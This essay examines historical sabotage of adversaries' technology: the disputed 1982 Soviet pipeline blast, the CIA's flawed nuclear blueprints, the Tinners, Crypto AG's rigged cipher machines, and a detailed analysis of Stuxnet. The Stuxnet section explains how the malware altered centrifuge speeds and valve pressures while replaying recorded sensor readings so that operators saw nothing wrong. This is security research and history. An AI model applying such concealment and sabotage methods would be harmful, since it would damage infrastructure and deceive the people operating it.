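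The export pipeline could not have exploded on any of these dates. RFE/RL says construction was just beginning in 1982, and Gustafson wrote that workers had laid just over half the pipe by early 1983. According to *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, a long and rather polemical essay that concludes the story is false, gas first flowed to Europe through it in January 1984. Other large lines from Urengoi were already carrying gas, so sabotage could have struck one of those, but that would not have cut the export earnings that Reed gave as a main target.

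### What three kilotons would take

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much gas the explosion needed. The new estimate here uses Gustafson's figures for the big Siberian lines, which had pipes 56 inches (1.42 metres) across and ran at 75 atmospheres.

Three kilometres of 56-inch gas pipeline can hold enough gas to release as much heat as three kilotons of TNT, which is about 12.5 terajoules. Burning a kilogram of methane, the main component of natural gas, releases about 50 megajoules, so releasing 12.5 terajoules takes about 250 tonnes. A 56-inch pipe has an internal cross-section of about 1.5 square metres, and methane at 75 atmospheres and a few degrees above freezing weighs about 60 kilograms per cubic metre, so each kilometre of pipe holds about 90 tonnes.

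Two large pipes burning side by side near Tobolsk could have released many times the energy of three kilotons of TNT as heat, which infrared satellites detect. An analyst who converted the heat of a long fire into tons of TNT could have arrived at Reed's figure even if there was no explosion, though nobody has shown how the Air Force made its estimate.

A three-kiloton blast would take far more gas than a fire releasing the same energy. When a gas cloud burns in the open, most of its energy heats the air and only a small share goes into the pressure wave. Five per cent is a generous assumption for methane over open country. At that rate, the blast would need 5,000 tonnes of gas, the contents of about 56 kilometres of pipe, or nearly half the distance between two compressor stations. At 1 per cent, it would need the gas in 280 kilometres of pipe. All this gas would have to escape and mix with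 air in the right proportions before anything lit it. Five thousand tonnes would make a flammable layer 20 metres deep over nearly four square kilometres, and because methane is lighter than air, the layer would keep rising and thinning.

In a 2011 article, which dont_shog_me_bro's page quotes in translation, V. D. Zakhmatov and two colleagues similarly argued, but without figures, that wind limits the power of gas explosions in the open, and that large ones need buildings and pipework around them, as at the Flixborough chemical plant in England. Zakhmatov, a Soviet explosives specialist, repaired pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen in 1980–82. He wrote that his team had helped with all the major pipeline accidents of those years and that he had never heard of this one.

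Pipelines can cause explosions in open country under the right conditions. In June 1989, gas from a leaking pipeline near Ufa exploded as two trains passed, and hundreds of people died. In the comments under Schneier on Security's *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), a reader recalls helping to carry burned passengers around a hospital in Chelyabinsk. But that pipeline carried liquefied petroleum gases, whose vapour is heavier than air and had collected in low ground. In one popular 2019 account of the 1982 story, a passing train ignites the gas, and its author may well have confused the two events.

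A three-kiloton blast would also have been hard to miss on the ground. The essay that calls the story false compares such a blast with the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, which had about the same force and broke windows 50 miles away. Tobolsk was about 30 miles from the April fire, and nobody has reported broken windows there.

### Could the software have done it?

Zakhmatov's main objection was that operators ran Soviet pipelines largely by hand. He wrote that computers took over only at the end of the 1990s, and that even then a dispatcher checked their signals. Relief valves along the line would also have released excess pressure without computer control.

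He may have overstated this. The Soviets did want computer control for the export line. According to the essay just mentioned, a 1982 CIA report named Thomson-CSF, the French firm where Vetrov's friend Prévost worked, as the winner of the contract, and the firm finished the system only in 1991. If both statements are right, the Soviets had little need to steal a control system for the line because they had already bought one, and no such system was running there in 1982. They might still have tried Canadian software on an older line, but no source says they did.

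Even if they did, and the relief valves stuck, software could not have pushed a compressor beyond its physical limits, and Gustafson reported that the network was badly short of compressor capacity. But he also wrote that Soviet-made 56-inch pipe was unreliable above 55 atmospheres, so a program that ran such a pipe at 75 might have burst it. That could have caused a serious accident, but a burst pipe usually means a leak or a fire, and even Reed said that the planners had expected leaks.

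Hiding the code would have been easier than some critics think. Inside Story mentions experts who believed nobody could have concealed such a trap in the simple software of 1982. Anyone who read the whole program might well have found it, but a trial run of a few weeks would not have triggered a trap set to go off after several months.

Weiss's own claim about turbines doesn't have these problems. In December 1981, a few weeks before he went to see Casey, the United States blocked exports of General Electric parts for the gas turbines meant to drive the export line's compressors. Soviet buyers therefore had good reason to look for turbines on the black market, and a defective turbine would simply have broken down. This doesn't prove that anyone supplied a defective one.

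### The missing records

Thomas Rid examined the story in a 2012 article, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, which asked whether any cyberattack had ever been violent enough to count as war. He judged the evidence "so thin and questionable" that the story could not count as a proven case. He pointed out that the press in 1982 did not report the explosion, although it reported other Soviet pipeline accidents, and that the CIA had not confirmed it even after releasing its account of the Farewell Dossier.

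The lack of press coverage is weaker evidence against the explosion than it seems. According to Pchelintsev, the Tobolsk fire burned two major pipelines and cut off a large city, yet it also stayed out of the news until 2004. General Brusnitsin's failure to mention an explosion is stronger evidence. The most drastic example in his 1990 account was a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a shoe factory, and he would probably have cited a pipeline explosion instead if he had known of one.

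The explosion that Reed described almost certainly did not happen. More likely, American satellites saw a large pipeline fire, perhaps the one near Tobolsk, and Weiss or Reed connected it years later with a real sabotage programme.

The satellite log could test this, since it should give the time and place of whatever alarmed the White House. An entry for April near Tobolsk would disprove the sabotage story. An entry for late October on another pipeline would show that Pchelintsev was wrong or lying, but not what caused the fire. Seismic stations monitoring nuclear tests should have recorded a three-kiloton surface blast, but would have recorded little or nothing from a fire. The Soviet commission's report would show whether its investigators examined the control system or only the pipe. Connecting any of this with the CIA would still require the agency's project file, the Canadian company's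 records or the altered program itself. Weiss's unpublished notes may be easier to find, and would at least show whether he ever wrote down that a pipeline had exploded.

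## Court files and official inquiries: flawed blueprints, altered parts and rigged cipher machines

No court ever examined the American sabotage of Soviet imports. The CIA's attempt in 2000 to pass flawed nuclear plans to Iran did reach court, because the government prosecuted a former officer, Jeffrey Sterling, for leaking it. At his trial in Virginia in January 2015, jurors saw CIA cables from the time and heard from the officers who had run the operation. In Switzerland, judges and a parliamentary committee examined two more cases, one involving centrifuge equipment and the other cipher machines.

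### Operation Merlin

According to trial testimony summarised in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, the CIA began work in the summer of 1996. Reconstructing a working design for one component of a nuclear weapon from a Russian source's information took nine months. Scientists at an American national laboratory then spent eight months adding flaws and testing them, and a separate group of experts reviewed the altered plans.

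The courier was another Russian, known in court as Merlin. He had worked at Arzamas-16, a Soviet nuclear weapons plant, and had moved to the United States in the mid-1990s. Early in 2000 he went to Vienna, posing as a scientist with secrets to sell. AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reported that he had trouble finding the Iranians' address. He eventually left the plans there, wrapped in newspaper.

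The officer in charge, Robert S., declared success in his cables, but he could report only that the plans had been delivered, and the record of that delivery is incomplete. emptywheel's *DOJ Doesn't Want You To Think CIA Doctored Evidence*, a critical blog post on the trial, points out that the government produced no report by Merlin on what he did in Vienna, and that the government's account of the letter he enclosed with the plans was sketchy. The blogger suspects that a trip report once existed and disappeared when it became inconvenient, but nobody has proved this. No public evidence shows that an Iranian engineer ever built anything from the plans.

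James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, had the story by April 2003, when Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked the newspaper not to print it. The editors agreed. Risen published it in his book *State of War* in January 2006. He wrote that Merlin had spotted a flaw as soon as he saw the plans. Iranian scientists might do the same, Risen argued, then correct the errors and keep the rest, in which case the CIA would have helped Iran towards a bomb.

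Prosecutors answered this charge in the *United States’ Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015). They wrote that nuclear experts and senior officials had vetted the programme, that the CIA had used it against other countries, and that the laboratory's team leader had testified that it was meant to "do no harm". They added that Sterling had praised the operation in his cables and invented his worries only when his legal claims against the CIA were failing. They also listed the people and offices, including the House intelligence committee, to whom he had never complained while he worked on the programme or pursued those claims. The list omits the Senate intelligence committee, whose staff Sterling had met in March 2003 to criticise the operation.

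The jury convicted Sterling on all nine counts, and the Fourth Circuit upheld all but one in *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (2017). But the jury had to decide whether Sterling leaked secrets that could damage the country, which did not require deciding whether the plans were safe to give to Iran.

The testimony on that point was mixed. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2015), Merlin called it "a brilliant operation", but he did badly under cross-examination, and the CIA had paid him several hundred thousand dollars. The prosecution denied that the flaws were obvious. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Government calls three former and current CIA officers to testify* reports that one of Merlin's case officers gave contradictory evidence about how much he knew about the blueprints.

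Even if Merlin spotted a flaw at once, an Iranian engineer without his experience in a Soviet weapons plant might have missed it. An obvious error could also have distracted a reader from subtler ones. But the American review doesn't prove the CIA right either, because the reviewers had limited time before the delivery, whereas Iran could study the plans for years and compare them with anything else it acquired.

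The trial also caused trouble for the IAEA, which was investigating whether Iran had worked on a bomb. Another article in Common Dreams (2015) cited a Bloomberg report from Vienna and predicted that the agency would re-examine American claims about Iran. Doing so would be reasonable, since an inspector who finds a weapon drawing in an Iranian file needs to know whether Iranians drew it or the CIA sent it.

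### What the Swiss court could say about the Tinners

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum equipment, had known A. Q. Khan since the 1970s. He and his sons Urs and Marco supplied the smuggling network through which Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya and others. Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht) convicted all three of aiding the production of nuclear weapons, after a plea bargain, in its *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012). They had trained technicians, equipped workshops in Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia, and made centrifuge parts.

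The court also found that the Tinners had agreed to work with the American authorities while carrying on their business. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, who observed the trial, describes a one-million-dollar contract dated 18 June 2003 with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. The prosecutors ended the period covered by the charges on that day.

The judges wrote that it remained open whether the Tinners had helped to expose Libya's programme or even obstructed it by "sabotage", because the Swiss government had destroyed the files documenting their work with the Americans.

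The government had ordered the destruction on 14 November 2007 because, it said, the files contained blueprints for nuclear weapons, which had reached the Tinners through Khan's network. GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), an inquiry by the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, concluded that this did not justify destroying everything. The United States had suggested that a nuclear-armed state keep the blueprints safe and let Swiss prosecutors continue to consult them, but ministers never considered this. They met American demands by destroying the ordinary evidence along with the blueprints. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files. Former Bush administration officials told *The New York Times* that the main purpose was to hide the family's links with the CIA, according to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008).

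Enough evidence survived for a conviction. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a copy of the federal police's final report, with 39 binders of annexes, in an archive. But the seized computer drives and their forensic copies were gone.

Accounts differ on when the Tinners began working for the CIA. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, summarising the *Times*, says the agency recruited Urs in 2000. Friedrich said in court that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers suggested that the work began only in 2003. A remark by Gary Samore, who handled non-proliferation at the National Security Council when the operation began, supports the earlier date, because he left that post in early 2001. The date matters because the first doctored equipment linked to the family was on the market by 2000.

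### Altered pumps and broken centrifuges

A centrifuge enrichment plant depends on vacuum pumps because its rotors must spin in a vacuum. *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (Broad and Sanger, 2008) reports, citing diplomats and officials, that IAEA inspectors in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004 found identical pumps that looked sound but did not work properly. The inspectors reportedly traced the pumps from Pfeiffer Vacuum, a German manufacturer, to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The National quotes this passage in *The CIA and the AQ Khan nuclear network*.

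The sales trail is better evidence of sabotage than the faults are. Any factory can make a faulty pump, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for pumps sold to an American weapons laboratory to end up in Iran and Libya. However, this account reached the public through unnamed officials, and reporters did not have the inspectors' own findings.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, the German magazine *Focus* reported in 2005 that seven such pumps, sold to national laboratories in 2000, had reached Iran and Libya. An official close to the IAEA said one of them reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. The institute did not know whether the Tinners were involved, and warned that they and their sympathisers had often exaggerated their services to the CIA to avoid prosecution.

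Sabotage could have done little to further delay Libya's centrifuge programme. According to an IAEA report summarised in the Swiss judgment, parts for the country's advanced centrifuges arrived in large quantities from December 2002. Libya could not assemble the centrifuges because it had no rotors.

The power supplies at Natanz did much more visible damage, destroying about 50 centrifuges in an accident in 2006. In January 2007 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, said that someone had "manipulated" some of the equipment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes*. A cascade of 164 machines that loses 10 per cent a year would take about three years to lose 50. Losing that many in one accident suggests a failure in something the machines shared, such as their electricity supply. But poor manufacture could also make a power supply fail, and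 Aghazadeh had an interest in blaming foreigners for an expensive accident.

The claim that the Tinners delivered the faulty supplies rests on reporters' sources. The Swiss charges concerned Libya, but they show that the family equipped a workshop in Turkey with machinery for encasing centrifuge motors in resin. The suspect supplies reportedly came from Turkey, so a connection is possible. However, all three Tinners were in custody by September 2005, so any delivery they made themselves must have come well before the accident.

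Iranian officials have continued to report tampering. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice-president, said in January 2025 that Iran had bought a platform for its centrifuges and found explosives inside it, according to JNS's *Iran claims Israel rigged uranium centrifuges with explosives*. He blamed Israel but did not make clear when this happened. Ilana Dayan, an Israeli television presenter, had told a similar story in 2021, but in her version the platform blew up inside Natanz. The two may have been describing different platforms. In either case the saboteurs used the supply chain, as with the pumps, but nobody would have mistaken explosives for an ordinary fault.

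### Crypto AG

From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. According to Swissinfo, it had more than 100 customer countries. Many of them bought machines with deliberately weakened encryption. The agencies wanted to read the messages, not disrupt them, so the operation was espionage, although it relied on sabotaged equipment.

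*The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in February 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history. The *Post* reported that the rigged machines' output looked like an endless stream of random characters but repeated often enough for American codebreakers to exploit.

The danger of repetition is easy to see in a simplified cipher. The sender turns the message M into numbers and adds a secret stream K, and the receiver subtracts K to recover M. If the machine uses the same stretch of K for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded text from the other:

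(M₁ + K) − (M₂ + K) = M₁ − M₂

Combining two messages enciphered with the same secret stream cancels out the stream and leaves the two original messages mixed together. Codebreakers can often separate them because language is so regular. Every message still decodes correctly at the other end, so testing whether the machine works will not reveal the flaw. The buyer has to analyse the cipher itself to find it.

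In November 2020, the parliamentary delegation that had examined the Tinner files completed its own inquiry and confirmed the main facts of the CIA's history, which might have been boastful because it is a participant's account. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* reports that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had used the weakness to read foreign messages itself. This is stronger confirmation than any memoir, because a third country had exploited the flaw. Overseers heard of it only in 2019, about a year after the operation ended, according to Vumetric's *Swiss spies knew about Crypto AG compromise* (2020).

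Some customers had suspected the truth decades earlier, including Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. According to the *Post*, a Crypto expert working for the Americans flew to Buenos Aires and told officials that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, had probably broken an old speech scrambler, but that the main machines were safe. Argentina kept buying from the company. In 1986 Ronald Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, which gave every customer a reason to worry.

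Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Interrogating him could not settle whether Crypto's machines were rigged, because he did not know who owned the company. After his release he told the press about his suspicions, and several governments suspended or cancelled contracts. Iran resumed buying from Crypto almost immediately. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto machines. The company denied it and stayed in business for more than twenty years after that.

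Without proof that Crypto's machines were rigged, a buyer could reasonably conclude that keeping them was less risky than switching. A ministry that dropped Crypto had to replace the machines in its embassies, retrain its clerks and find a supplier it trusted more. Another foreign company might also have had a hidden owner, and designing a cipher at home risked a worse mistake.

### The dates

The four key dates of these cases are often approximate, and for Crypto AG they differ from one customer to the next.

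| Case | First effect | Fault noticed | Sabotage recognised | Author named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Merlin | None known; delivered early 2000 | Unknown | Unknown; public from 2006 | 2006 |
| Vacuum pumps | Unknown; sold in 2000 | By 2003–2004 | 2003–2004, by inspectors | In press reports, 2005–2008 |
| Power supplies at Natanz | 2006 | 2006 | By January 2007 | In press reports, by 2008 |
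| Crypto AG | By 1970 | No visible fault | Suspected by 1982; confirmed in 2020 | 1995 in the press; confirmed in 2020 |

The power supplies have the shortest known lag, a year or less, and caused the most conspicuous damage. The rigged cipher machines caused no damage, and that operation lasted almost half a century. Merlin's plans could have misled their readers for up to six years, after which an American book would have ended the deception even if no Iranian had found an error.

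### When the target finds the flaw

A doctored item has to be mostly genuine or the target will not use it. If the target finds and corrects the flaw, the genuine material can help its programme. The FBI's altered chemical weapons research went wrong in this way and reportedly helped the Soviet Union develop Novichok.

Suppose a flawed plan delays a rival programme by 24 months if the engineers trust it, but speeds the programme up by 36 months if they find and fix the errors. If q is the chance that they find and fix them, the average delay is 24(1 − q) − 36q months, which is positive only when q is below 40 per cent. At 60 per cent, the plan speeds the programme up by an average of 12 months.

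To "do no harm", the makers of Merlin's plans had to ensure that even a corrected copy would give Iran almost no help. That depended on what Iran already knew, which the CIA could only estimate. Khan's network also traded in weapon blueprints, including those that the Swiss later destroyed. An engineer with one of those sets could have compared it with Merlin's, gained confidence in the parts that matched, and looked for mistakes where they differed.

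A target usually gains less from repairing sabotaged equipment than from correcting a flawed blueprint, because repairing a pump yields only one working pump. But discovering the sabotage also warns the target about the dealer who sold the equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that clumsy American efforts to protect the Tinners had alerted Iran to sabotaged equipment in general, which would have put other doctored parts at risk of discovery.

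After Syrian officials complained about their Crypto machines in the 1970s, the company sent an engineer named Peter Frutiger to Damascus. According to the *Post*, he apparently repaired the weaknesses without permission. American codebreakers suddenly could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto dismissed him in 1977.

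## Analysis of code: how Stuxnet damaged centrifuges and hid the damage

Outsiders rarely get to examine a doctored pump or a rigged cipher machine, but they could examine Stuxnet because the worm copied itself onto about 100,000 computers and anti-virus companies collected thousands of samples. Analysts found that it could damage gas centrifuges in two ways. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and later versions changed the rotors' speed. Stuxnet's makers designed both attacks so that the plant's operators would keep seeing normal readings.

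### A complaint about crashing computers

In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, Kaspersky (2011) interviewed Sergey Ulasen, who found the worm while working for VirusBlokAda, a small anti-virus company in Belarus. A customer in Iran had complained that computers kept crashing and restarting. Ulasen first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a conflict between programs, but then heard that machines with a fresh copy of Windows were crashing too. The malicious files he found carried a genuine digital certificate, which is used to verify a program's maker, and his team concluded that someone had stolen it. He tried to warn Microsoft, got no proper answer and published his findings.

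VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier* (updated February 2011) by the American security company Symantec. Others soon noticed that it searched for Siemens software used to control industrial machinery. In testimony included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter said that researchers at first took the worm for a spying tool meant to steal factory designs.

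### Into an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, according to Albright and colleagues, so the worm had to reach them the way engineers' files did. Industrial controllers are small computers that read sensors and operate valves or motors. They have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and may carry project files between machines on memory sticks.

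The early version spread only inside these project files. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, named it after the version number found in its code. The 2009 and 2010 versions could also spread across local networks, and from memory sticks to computers without Siemens software. Between them, they exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

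Infected computers with an internet connection could fetch new versions from the attackers' servers, and computers on the same network passed updates to each other. But nobody could control the worm inside an isolated plant, so its makers had to write every decision into the code beforehand, which later allowed analysts to reconstruct the plan in detail.

Each copy of the later worm also kept a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The lists do not show who took the worm from these organisations into Natanz.

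### How the worm recognised its target

Stuxnet did no damage on most of the networks it reached, because it checked for particular equipment before changing any motor speeds. It looked for a certain model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Tehran. The motors also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, far above the 50 or 60 hertz of a motor connected straight to the mains.

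The code could handle six groups of 31 converters, or 186 in all. That fits Langner's description of the plant, in which each of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade has its own converter. Albright and colleagues thought a cascade might have as few as two converters, so 33 converters would suggest a whole hall of cascades, but the layout in the code fits Langner's description better.

The valve attack had stricter checks. It read the labels that the plant's engineers had given valves and sensors in their control software. The labels had to match halls numbered A21 to A28, with cascades of up to 164 machines in 15 stages of the right sizes. McDonald and colleagues point out that public descriptions of Natanz mention halls A24, A26 and A28. The program then scored up to 18 cascades by how they were set up and attacked the six with the highest scores. Langner suggested that whoever supplied this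 information knew the plant in great detail.

### Between the engineer and the controller

To alter a controller unnoticed, Stuxnet replaced the part of the Siemens software that Windows computers use to communicate with controllers. The replacement passed on most requests unchanged. But when an engineer asked to see the program stored in the controller, the replacement returned a copy with the attack code removed. When the engineer loaded a new program, it infected that as well.

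An engineer who checked the controller from an infected laptop would have found nothing wrong. The added code was visible from a clean computer, but the engineer would have needed a reason to use one.

### The valve attack

The early version of Stuxnet caused damage by closing the valves that isolate failing centrifuges. After infecting a controller, it waited for the cascades to settle into steady running, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded the plant's sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds and began to replay them. Next it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of the six chosen cascades. It isolated every centrifuge in the stages at the two ends, where enriched and depleted gas leave the cascade, and none in the stage where fresh gas enters. In the other stages, it chose centrifuges from a random starting point so that engineers would not see the same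 ones affected each time.

Gas kept flowing in and could no longer leave normally. Natanz had relief valves that should have opened as the pressure rose. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attack code recalibrated the pressure sensors so that the valve controllers read any pressure as normal.

This phase ended when the pressure near the feed stage had risen more than fivefold, or after about two hours at most. The program then opened almost all of another set of valves, probably to empty the cascade into a waste tank. For about seven more minutes it kept up the false readings and blocked the operators' commands, then it waited until it could attack again.

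The fivefold limit is close to the pressure at which the gas turns solid. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the normal pressure at the rotor wall was 20 to 30 torr (an atmosphere is 760), and that uranium hexafluoride solidifies at about 130 torr at 27°C. Five times the normal pressure would be 100 to 150 torr. Solid deposits on the wall can make a rotor crash. The institute calculated that an attack could destroy up to 30 machines in a cascade, or all 54 that were still open if the feed-stage machines also failed. Gas trapped inside the 110 isolated machines would keep circulating and heat up, which might damage them too.

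McDonald and colleagues think the attackers expected the pressure to reach five times its normal value and cause serious damage. Langner thinks the attackers meant to stop before the gas solidified, because solidification would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause. Whether the gas solidified would have depended on the temperature and on the normal pressure, which Langner believes Iran kept low to spare its rotors. If he is right about the low pressure, the gas may well not have solidified even at five times that level.

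### The speed attack

The later versions attacked the frequency converters that set the motors' speed. In Symantec's analysis, the code waited until the motors had run within the expected range for about 13 days. It then set the converters to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it set them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes and then to 1,064 hertz. After another 27 days the cycle started again at 1,410 hertz. Zetter's testimony gives the higher speed as 1,400 hertz and puts 13 days between the speed-up and the slowdown, whereas Symantec puts the 13-day wait before the first speed-up.

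At this pace, a cascade would spend less than eight hours a year under attack, so an engineer who inspected it at a random moment would have less than one chance in a thousand of catching an attack.

To see what 1,410 hertz does to a centrifuge, take a rotor 10 centimetres wide that turns once per hertz. The speed of its rim is v = πdf, where d is the diameter and f the number of turns per second:

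- at 1,064 hertz, v = π × 0.10 × 1,064 ≈ 334 metres per second
- at 1,410 hertz, v = π × 0.10 × 1,410 ≈ 443 metres per second

The stress in a thin spinning tube is about ρv², where ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed of the tube wall. Raising the rotor from its usual 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz therefore multiplies the stress by (1,410 ÷ 1,064)² ≈ 1.76. For aluminium at 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, the stress rises from about 310 to 550 megapascals. Albright and colleagues put the limit for the IR-1's aluminium tubes at 440 to 450 metres per second, or about 540 to 570 megapascals, so at 1,410 hertz the rotor would be on the verge of breaking apart.

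By the same arithmetic, if the rotor wall is a millimetre thick, gas at 150 torr adds only about one megapascal of stress, so the valve attack could hardly have burst a rotor by pressure alone. The danger to the rotors came from solid deposits and heat.

The rotors may never have reached 1,410 hertz. Albright and colleagues found that the code set the Vacon converters to raise the speed by only about 0.35 hertz a second. At that rate, a rotor starting from 1,064 hertz would need more than 16 minutes to reach the top speed. The attack lasted 15 minutes, enough to reach 1,381 hertz, where the stress is 68 per cent above normal. Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 hertz, and from there a rotor would reach only 1,324 hertz. Either speed might still set off a vibration that breaks the rotor. The 50-minute slowdown could also have fallen far short, lowering the speed by less than 200 hertz.

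### What the operators saw

During the valve attack, Stuxnet played the 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop. The controller's regular program also received them, so the automatic alarms did not go off and the screens showed nothing wrong. Langner (2011) noted that he had published this finding on 15 November 2010 and that Symantec confirmed it the following February.

A two-hour attack would have repeated the loop about 350 times. Someone who plotted the pressure over those two hours might have noticed the same small fluctuations recurring exactly every 21 seconds, but nobody watching only the current value would have seen anything odd.

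Analysts disagree about how the speed attack hid itself. Symantec reported that the worm stored normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner wrote in 2013 that this is a common mistake and that only the valve attack replayed a recording. In his account, the speed attack suspended the controller's regular program, which left the last normal speeds in the memory that supplied the displays. On either account, the operators would have seen normal speeds. A frozen speed reading is quite convincing because a centrifuge's speed hardly changes in normal running, whereas pressure constantly fluctuates.

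The attack also switched off the converters' warnings and, according to Symantec, could prevent an emergency shutdown that depended on the infected controller. It did not interfere with the separate system that isolates failing centrifuges, so the dots representing broken machines on the control-room screens changed from green to grey. This had happened at Natanz before, and press photographs from President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show grey dots on a screen.

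The speed attack was much easier to detect than the valve attack. Langner pointed out that it blocked normal control for up to an hour, which an experienced engineer troubleshooting the speed control would eventually have noticed. Workers without ear protection might also have heard it. Even a fall of 200 hertz from 1,064 would lower the pitch of a rotor's hum by more than three semitones, and 164 centrifuges would change pitch together.

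### Wear and confusion

Langner called Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon". He thought the attackers could have destroyed far more centrifuges at once but preferred to shorten the machines' lives and make the engineers doubt their own competence. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in storage, so it could have replaced even a total loss. A sudden mass failure would also have prompted a search for a single cause.

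The valve attack fits this reading well because its code constantly checked the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, and stopped the attack at a limit. The speed attack fits less well because its top speed was so close to the rotor's breaking point. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attackers changed methods to destroy more machines than the valve attack could. But if the attackers had expected 15 minutes at high speed to destroy every rotor, they would have had little reason to plan a slowdown for the following month. They also left the isolation system running, although Langner says that a small piece of code they had already written could have disabled it. They probably wanted more breakages than before, but still few enough for Iran to blame them on poor centrifuges.

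### Why the later versions took more risks

The early version looked much like an ordinary Siemens project file. The only superficial oddity Langner found was that it had no copyright notice or licence terms. This version also made each infected computer crash once, 20 days after installation, but a single crash is easy to ignore.

The June 2009 version spread by itself, and the 2010 versions also used stolen certificates and exploited a newly discovered Windows flaw that let the worm run as soon as someone viewed the contents of a memory stick. Any anti-virus analyst would have wanted a closer look at these features. VirusBlokAda's report described the Windows flaw, so Ulasen must have found one of the 2010 versions.

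Langner suggests that the attackers could no longer get their software directly onto the computers of people who worked at Natanz, or that outside firms they could not reach had installed the speed controls. A worm that spread by itself would solve either problem. He also speculates that new people took over the operation, cared more about testing a new kind of weapon than about Iran's centrifuges, and saw some benefit in letting the world find out. The loss of access is the better explanation because it accounts for the specific changes in the code. The rest is guesswork about motives, and people who needed to reach a closed plant quickly might have accepted the same risks without wanting to show off.

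### Dating the operation

Most of the build dates in Stuxnet 0.5 fall around 2001, but McDonald and colleagues consider them unreliable and relied instead on records kept by outsiders, such as the registrations of the web addresses for the attackers' servers. All four addresses displayed the home page of an invented advertising agency called Media Suffix. The build dates in later versions agree with the times of first infection recorded on infected computers.

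| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Registration of server addresses | Registration record |
| 15 November 2007 | Version 0.5 reaches a public scanning service | Submission record |
| 22 June 2009 | Makers build the first known self-spreading version | Build date; first infection 12 hours later |
| 4 July 2009 | Version 0.5 stops spreading | Date set in the code |
| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | Makers build two further versions | Build dates; infections within weeks |
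| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda reports the worm | Public report |
| November 2010 | Analysts link the worm to Iranian centrifuges | Published analyses |
| February 2013 | Symantec publishes its analysis of version 0.5 | Public report |

Preparations had therefore begun by late 2005, before Natanz had any large cascades to attack. The new version was ready 12 days before the old one was due to stop spreading, which suggests the replacement was planned. But the stop date only prevented new infections. Langner found that the attackers had no way to switch off a controller they had already infected, so the valve attack could have continued at Natanz after July 2009.

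Analysts did not identify the centrifuges as the target until about five months after the worm's discovery. In an early commentary, Schneier reported that many people inferred a specific target from the code, but he knew of no physical damage and believed that the worm had infected Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. In November, the clues about frequency converters pointed to the centrifuges. A month later, Albright and colleagues reported an even closer match. An official had told them in a private interview in 2008 that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, the exact value to which the worm returned the motors. In a blog post at the end of the year, Langner wrote that he had read the institute's report several times before he noticed that a cascade has 164 centrifuges, which matched the valve code's array of 164 by 6.

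If the valve attack ran in late 2007, more than five years passed before Symantec showed that this version was circulating then. Analysts linked the speed attack to centrifuges about 16 months after the earliest date it could have had an effect. Iran may have understood what was happening earlier, but the public evidence suggests otherwise. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* says that in January 2010 the unusual failures apparently puzzled the technicians at Natanz as much as they did the international inspectors. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed his findings with interest. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent the virus "one year and several months ago". That fits June 2009, but analysts had already publicly suggested that the worm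 was about a year old.

### How spreading gave it away

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. A popular explanation for this spread is that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz onto the internet when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner rejects this because an infected controller held only the payload and could not pass the worm back to a computer.

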